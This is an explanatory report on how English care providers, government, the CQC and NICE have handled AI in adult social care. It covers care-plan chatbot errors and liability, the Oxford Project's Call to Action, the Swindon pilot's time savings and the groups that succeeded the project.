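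So the agency's policy should describe the check in detail. The assessor goes through her notes line by line and confirms that each need appears in the draft, then goes through the draft and confirms that each statement has a source in her notes. The first pass catches omissions, such as the missing thickener, and the second catches invented statements. The manager should count the time this takes when working out whether the chatbot saves any. Logging corrections would also help, because an assessor who approves thirty drafts without changing a word has probably stopped reading them closely.

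### Who answers for an error

Suppose the draft leaves out the thickener and the assessor misses it. A weekend worker follows the plan and gives Mrs Hughes ordinary tea, and she chokes. The care workers expect an employer to take full responsibility if staff followed its procedures. That protects the weekend worker, but whether it protects the assessor depends on how the agency wrote the procedure. If the procedure only required her to check the output, the agency can argue that she didn't, since she missed the thickener. If it required her to make the two passes and she made them, she has a much better case.

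The care workers' statement is a list of expectations, so it does not bind the agency. The law gives care workers some protection, because employers are usually liable for their staff's negligence at work, but it does not stop an employer from disciplining the assessor. Care workers are still asking who is responsible when AI influences a decision, and Care Talk warns that, without clear answers, liability could shift onto them while they lose control over their work.

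The Institute for Ethics in AI regards responsibility as shared between government, developers and users, and expects that holding them to account will require adapting existing systems and possibly creating new ones. The pledge also covers accountability, but it is voluntary and therefore a weak basis for a claim against the supplier. The agency would need contract terms covering faulty output. It should also keep the assessor's notes, the chatbot's draft and the final plan as separate records. Otherwise nobody could tell whether the thickener was missing from the notes, dropped by the software or deleted by a person, and the blame would probably fall on whoever signed the plan.

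### The evaluation framework

A project working group was preparing a framework for evaluating how care organisations govern AI, which could have helped the agency judge its own governance. The white paper listed the framework as "not yet published" in April 2025, and it is unclear whether it has appeared since. In July 2026, Green wrote that the AI Alliance in Care, which grew out of the Oxford Project, was producing governance recommendations for technology companies and care providers. These may partly overlap with the framework.

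The agency can measure some things without a framework, such as the number of corrections per draft and whether clients recognise themselves in their plans. It cannot measure bias this way, because forty clients are too few to reveal a difference of 5% or 8% and no two have identical needs. Suppliers are better placed to measure it. Rickman has published the code for the experiment, along with invented case notes to run it on, and recommends that regulators who want fair systems require such tests for models used in long-term care. A manager can already ask a supplier for the results of such a test on the version of the model the agency would use.

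## How government and regulators responded

At its summit in March 2025, the Oxford Project launched a Call to Action addressed to governments, regulators and everyone involved in care. The Institute for Ethics in AI lists six requests, which in short are:

1. Adopt the project's guidance.
2. Include people who draw on care, unpaid carers and care workers in decisions.
3. Develop AI guidelines and accountability structures, with government and regulators working together.
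4. Build support for inclusive, human-centred design of care technology.
5. Support new business models in care technology.
6. Make sure that national technology standards fit the law and ethical principles.

By December 2026 the government and the CQC had acted on several of these, but mostly without mentioning the project. The government already had its own plans before March 2025, and other organisations wanted similar things, so a document that resembles the Call to Action may not have been influenced by it. A credit, a link or a distinctive phrase would be better evidence of influence.

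Stephen Kinnock, then the care minister, sent the summit a friendly video message. He wanted AI to enhance human care rather than replace it, and said the government would like to work with the participants on responsible adoption. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford summit paves way for ethical AI in social care*, he saw opportunities in using data analysis to predict crises and chatbots to help people navigate the care system. The published parts of the message do not commit the government to any of the six requests.

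In *Social Services*, a written answer to Parliament that July, Kinnock (2025) said the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) was not developing a digital strategy for people who use social care, but was working on standards and guidance for care technology. Writing for the Nuffield Trust, Lobont (2026) pointed out in *Clear the fog* that the NHS, by contrast, has a ten-year plan that relies heavily on AI.

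### Is the project's guidance now official?

On 23 October 2026 the Institute for Ethics in AI wrote that it was pleased to see the project's outputs become "part of the official government guidance for social care". It probably meant the Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026), a web page for care providers published on 29 September. The page's opening summary credits the project with bringing organisations together to discuss the ethics of AI, and links to the guidance they co-produced.

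This is a success for a voluntary project, because managers who look up the government's advice will find a link to the Oxford guidance near the top. But the link does not give the guidance official status. The summary mentions the guidance without telling care providers to follow it or stating that the department agrees with it.

The project may have influenced the government's page more than the link suggests. According to Dementia Community's *Updated guidance and resources published as ‘Digitising adult social care’ moves*, the page updates guidance from the Digitising Social Care website. It includes the same four kinds of tool that the Homecare Association listed when that website published its AI guidance in July 2025.

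The Homecare Association also sent readers to the Digital Care Hub, one of the project's organisers, to find out how the guidance was developed. The three meetings of care providers that informed the guidance may therefore have been meetings of the project's own working group, which would make Oxford's claim close to literally true. But the Digital Care Hub also advises DHSC separately from the project, so the meetings could have been part of that work instead.

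The government's advice on care plans is close to the project's. The government warns that there is little evidence that generative AI can create truly personalised plans, and says a member of staff must review any plan the AI helps to write. Almost everyone who has written about AI in care also calls for staff review, so that requirement is weak evidence of where the advice came from.

Other parts of the page are less like the project's work. The page goes through the tools one by one and explains what each can do, whereas the value-led approach starts with what matters in care. It also describes a sensor system as having "the capability to think independently", much like a human. The project's white paper had warned readers against crediting language models with understanding, a warning the page's writer probably did not heed.

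On 20 November 2026, the Department for Education and DHSC jointly issued a second official document, *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026). It is non-statutory guidance for England and covers both children's and adults' care. It is mainly for councils, but its principles also apply to other organisations that provide care, and it comes with a quick guide for practitioners.

The Department of Health and Social Care's press release *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) describes the guidance as a "single national reference point" with principles covering governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight. In the same release, Isabelle Trowler, chief social worker at the Department for Education, said organisations must take responsibility for governing AI and supporting its use. Care workers had asked their employers for something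 similar in 2024.

Neither the press release nor the publication page mentions the Oxford Project or uses its definition or the term "value-led". The principles are compatible with the project's, but they would be compatible with almost any guidance on AI in public services. The announcement therefore provides no evidence that the project shaped the guidance.

"Single" is also optimistic, because an English home care manager now has the September page, the November guidance and a CQC statement to read, and the September page refers her to Oxford's documents as well. None of this is statutory guidance, which councils normally have to follow. In May 2026 Sutton Council's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in adult social care* told its staff that no statutory guidance on AI existed, and the November document did not change that.

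### What the CQC expects

If these documents conflict, a care provider should probably give most weight to the CQC's, because the CQC can act against providers that break its regulations. On 21 May 2026, the CQC published its position on AI, which sets out eleven principles that providers "must" follow to use AI in line with the regulations. The regulations are older and apply whatever technology a provider uses. They include person-centred care, dignity, consent, safe care and good governance.

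An inspector could act against the home care agency whose chatbot left the thickener out of Mrs Hughes's care plan, even without a rule about chatbots. The inspector could ask whether the agency had provided safe care and whether it had a working system for checking what the software produced. The agency would have broken no rule by ignoring the Oxford guidance, but it could still face action over the care plan.

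The CQC also expects providers to offer non-digital routes to care where people need them, which partly answers what happens if Mrs Hughes refuses the software. The CQC does not say that a handwritten plan has to be ready as quickly.

The CQC's statement does much of what the Call to Action asked of regulators, but it does not mention the Oxford Project. The CQC says it aligned its principles with those of the British Medical Association and the World Health Organization, both of which were writing about health. The CQC's principles overlap heavily with the project's, but it could have got all of the shared content from the medical documents and its own regulations.

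The official response is weakest on accountability. The CQC lists unclear liability among the risks of AI and expects "clear mechanisms" for dealing with harm, but doesn't say how to divide blame between employer, worker and supplier. It also doesn't assess or approve particular products, so a care provider can't look up whether a tool is acceptable. More guidance may follow, because the CQC is revising its inspection frameworks for care services and says it may write AI guidance for particular sectors.

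### Standards and evidence

The project made its request about national standards on the assumption that the government was already writing some. Wise (2025), who led DHSC's policy on care technology, told an audience that the government had committed to new national standards and trusted guidance in January 2025. That was two months before the Call to Action, so the decision to have standards can't be credited to the project, though the project could still have influenced their content.

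In May 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care announced in *Developing evidence standards for digital technologies in adult social care* that it had commissioned an evidence framework from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments and technologies for the NHS. The framework will set out what evidence developers and researchers should produce, and help councils and care providers judge it. NICE expects to publish it in spring 2027.

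The department said this is necessary because studies measure outcomes inconsistently, much of the evidence comes from suppliers, and buyers often rely on demonstrations or word of mouth. Its own September page shows how hard these problems are to avoid. It links to a case study on the Digital Care Hub's website about a care home where falls dropped by 84% after the home installed a smart lamp. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show what would happen in other homes, or how many falls this home would have had without the lamp.

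An advisory panel will guide NICE's work, and its members will include people with experience of care, care providers, councils, academics and technology suppliers. The Call to Action advocated this kind of collaboration, but the announcement doesn't mention the project, and co-design was already common in social care.

There has been less progress on inclusive design and new business models. The government pays to test and evaluate care technology, which may help some developers, but a panel that decides what counts as good evidence doesn't give disabled people a role in designing products. There is little sign of any response on business models. The request is also vague, so officials would have to work out which business models the project meant before they could act on it.

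### What the Swindon pilot measured

When ministers launched the November guidance, their main evidence was a pilot in Swindon Borough Council's adult social care service. An AI tool helped social workers with Care Act assessments, the conversations in which a council finds out what support someone needs. According to the Department of Health and Social Care, the average conversation fell from 1.5 hours to 30 minutes and the average write-up time from 4 hours to 1.5, reducing the total from 5.5 hours to 2.

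The department also reports a 63% reduction in administrative time. Write-ups alone fell by about that much, from 4 hours to 1.5, which suggests that the council did not count the conversation as administration. But one of the 3.5 hours saved came from shortening the conversation, which is time the social worker spends with the person.

Alison McGovern, the care minister in November 2026, said AI could move the focus from paperwork back to caring. The write-up figures fit this aim, but the conversation figures are harder to reconcile with it. The shorter conversations may be harmless, since a social worker who doesn't have to take notes can cover the same ground faster, and a long assessment is tiring for someone who is ill. Still, a two-thirds cut in conversation time seems a lot to attribute to note-taking. The press release doesn't include the number of assessments or a comparison group,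 so readers can't tell whether the cases before and during the pilot were similar.

A value-led test would count the hours too, because people waiting benefit if social workers can do more assessments. It would then involve asking the people assessed whether they had had time to say what mattered to them and whether they knew what the software was doing. Averages would not be enough, because the test would have to show that people like Mrs Hughes, who might speak slowly after her stroke, still got 90 minutes if they needed them.

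It would also check the results of the assessments. A second social worker could reassess a sample of people without the tool, to see whether any needs had gone unnoticed in the shorter conversations. The council could compare the support it offered before and during the pilot, including whether women and men with similar needs were treated alike. And it would track whether the 3.5 hours were used for follow-up visits or to cut posts.

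Some of the pilot's findings would do well in such a test. The tool particularly helped staff with visual impairments and those whose first language is not English, which improved equality as well as speed. The press release also mentions Hey Geraldine, an assistant that Peterborough's council built from the knowledge of an experienced occupational therapist. It has answered over 1,200 questions and saved about 15 minutes on each, or about 300 hours in total. To judge it by the values of care, one would need to know how often its answers were right and whether staff still asked a colleague when they should have.

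### Scotland and Wales

The DHSC documents and the CQC's statement apply only to England. In Wales, Social Care Wales, which supports and regulates the care workforce, published its *AI guide for social care in Wales* (2025) in July 2025. The guide explains how AI works, sets out principles for using it and covers informed consent. Welsh care staff therefore had a national guide more than a year before the English page appeared. A year later, Social Care Wales' *New resources to help you put our AI guide for social care* (2026) added material to help people apply the guide.

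Social Care Wales knew about the Oxford Project, having published an account of the 2025 summit. Its guide came out less than four months after the summit, so work on the guide had probably begun beforehand, though the project may still have influenced it.

The Scottish government's 2021 national AI strategy promises trustworthy, ethical and inclusive AI but is not specifically about care. Scottish providers have also had help of a less formal kind. Abbotsford Care coordinated the Scottish part of the discussions described in IMPACT's *Exploring the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in adult social care*, and Scottish Care was among the organisations that endorsed the Oxford Statement.

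### Do care providers know what is expected of them?

Two reports from 2026 suggest that many in the sector were still unsure. In October, *Care leaders lack regulatory clarity around AI governance, research finds* (Lepone, 2026) reported on a survey of 26 care leaders. Most used AI daily and felt somewhat or very confident with it, despite little formal training. They said the greatest obstacle to adopting AI successfully was a lack of clarity about governance requirements. Many had written their own policies, and the leaders did not feel empowered by regulators or by the councils and other bodies that buy care.

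They had also found that AI creates work, because somebody has to check its output for accuracy, completeness and bias.

The survey's 26 respondents can't represent about 18,500 care firms, and leaders who answer a survey about AI are probably keener on it than most. DHSC's September page says many providers have yet to introduce AI. The Institute for Ethics in AI and the Digital Care Hub carried out the survey with Care England and a company called Serene Care. The researchers had a stake in the result, because a finding that providers need more support suits organisations that offer it. According to Dementia Community's *Report documenting care leaders’ experiences of using AI published*, the survey is part of a larger study that includes 20 interviews and is due to be published in full later in 2026.

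The other report, which DHSC paid for, came from SCIE, the charity that held a session on AI and consent in August. *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026) combines what the 54 people at that session said with four discussions with suppliers and two with sector organisations. Lacey calls it an intelligence briefing, not formal research, and it reflects the views of councils more than those of care providers.

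The councils wanted national guidance sooner, even if it was provisional. They did not know, for example, whether they could use AI to record a mental capacity assessment, or how to tell a transcript from the software's interpretation of a conversation. Contributors also found it easier to show that a tool saved time than that it improved wellbeing or treated people fairly, which may partly explain why Swindon's headline results are in hours.

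Lacey's contributors and the Oxford Project gave councils different advice on one point. The contributors advised starting with a problem and the desired outcome before looking for a product, while the project's white paper warns against starting with a problem or an outcome. In practice, the difference is small if the outcome is something like "Mrs Hughes can stay at home and see people", but large if the outcome is a 10% cut in costs.

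Neither report can show whether the latest guidance has helped. The SCIE session took place before both government documents came out, and the survey's respondents had almost certainly answered before the September page appeared. But the councils still had basic questions about consent and capacity when they met, over two months after the CQC's statement.

### Objections to the project

The project's guidance is voluntary and nobody enforces it, and the organisers have never claimed otherwise. In slides from 2026, Thorn and Casson say they set the project up to fill a void in both good practice and regulation, and the Call to Action asks for regulation. Voluntary guidance was easier to defend in 2025, when care providers had almost nothing else to go on, than it is now that the CQC has set out what it expects. The project's guidance has to offer what official documents lack, such as a way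 for a resident or a care worker to judge an AI tool for themselves.

Critics can also point out that suppliers helped to write the pledge that they sign, and that the organisations endorsing the Oxford Statement in 2024 include the Access Group and System C, which both sell software to care services. Katie Thorn's reply, in Care Talk, is that the spread of AI can't be undone and the task is to manage it to meet the needs of people who draw on care. That is hard to do without suppliers, who know better than anyone where their products fail. This is a reason to ask suppliers what they know, but it doesn't show that they should help decide what counts as responsible, or that a pledge means much unless someone checks whether they keep it.

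The objection about money is harder to answer. A government that won't pay for enough staff may find it convenient to promise that AI will make up the difference. Lacey reports a concern that pressure to save money could push councils into using AI before they have thought through the law and the ethics. The organisers partly share this worry. Thorn writes that AI can't fix the sector's structural problems, and the Call to Action puts care, safety and fairness ahead of efficiency and cost. Yet none of its six requests is for more care funding, even though care workers had asked policymakers in their statement to fund pay and training alongside AI.

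That argument may now continue at the Casey Commission, the independent review of how England should provide and pay for adult social care. Green argues that the public must define what they value about care before they can tell the commission what social care is for. The report on the 26 care leaders also asked the commission to consider the role of AI.

### The successor organisations

The organisers announced an alliance at the 2025 summit to continue the work. According to Care Talk, it was to address practical questions, such as how to evaluate and govern AI tools and support the workforce, and to bring the Call to Action's principles into everyday practice and policy. People could opt in when they endorsed the Call to Action or signed the suppliers' pledge.

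The alliance took about a year to get going. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *AI and Social Care Summit* named it as co-host of the second summit, in March 2026, and promised to present it there. In July the institute called it the AI Alliance in Care and described it as a community of good practice. techUK, the technology trade association, listed it as the "AI in Care Alliance" when the two joined the Digital Care Hub and the National Care Forum in advertising a free training day for care providers on 16 November 2026.

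The training day offered a "vendor-neutral" way to identify good uses of AI, along with advice on running a small pilot and on what having a human in the loop means from day to day. This is probably more useful to a busy manager than another statement of principles. But the programme started with choosing the right problem to solve, so this time the alliance, too, endorsed an approach that did not begin with questions about values.

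The Institute for Ethics in AI set up a second successor project, the Caregiving AI Responsibility Initiative, with FamTech.org. FamTech.org is an American organisation for companies and investors in care technology, with over 250 members. The pilot programme aims to establish caregiving as a high-risk area for AI, hold research sessions with caregivers and older people in the United States, and write guidance for developers, policymakers and investors. In the long run, the partners want to create a Centre for Caregiving Innovation at Oxford.

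Industry is more central to this initiative than it was to the Oxford Project, where suppliers were one group among several. FamTech.org's executive director, Anna Steffeney, calls ethical AI "the commercial infrastructure" that a healthy and fundable care industry needs. Steffeney also co-wrote the July 2026 essay that accused AI companies of care-washing. The two positions are consistent if ethical products attract more investment, but investors' money will test the initiative's principles more than anything the Oxford Project faced.
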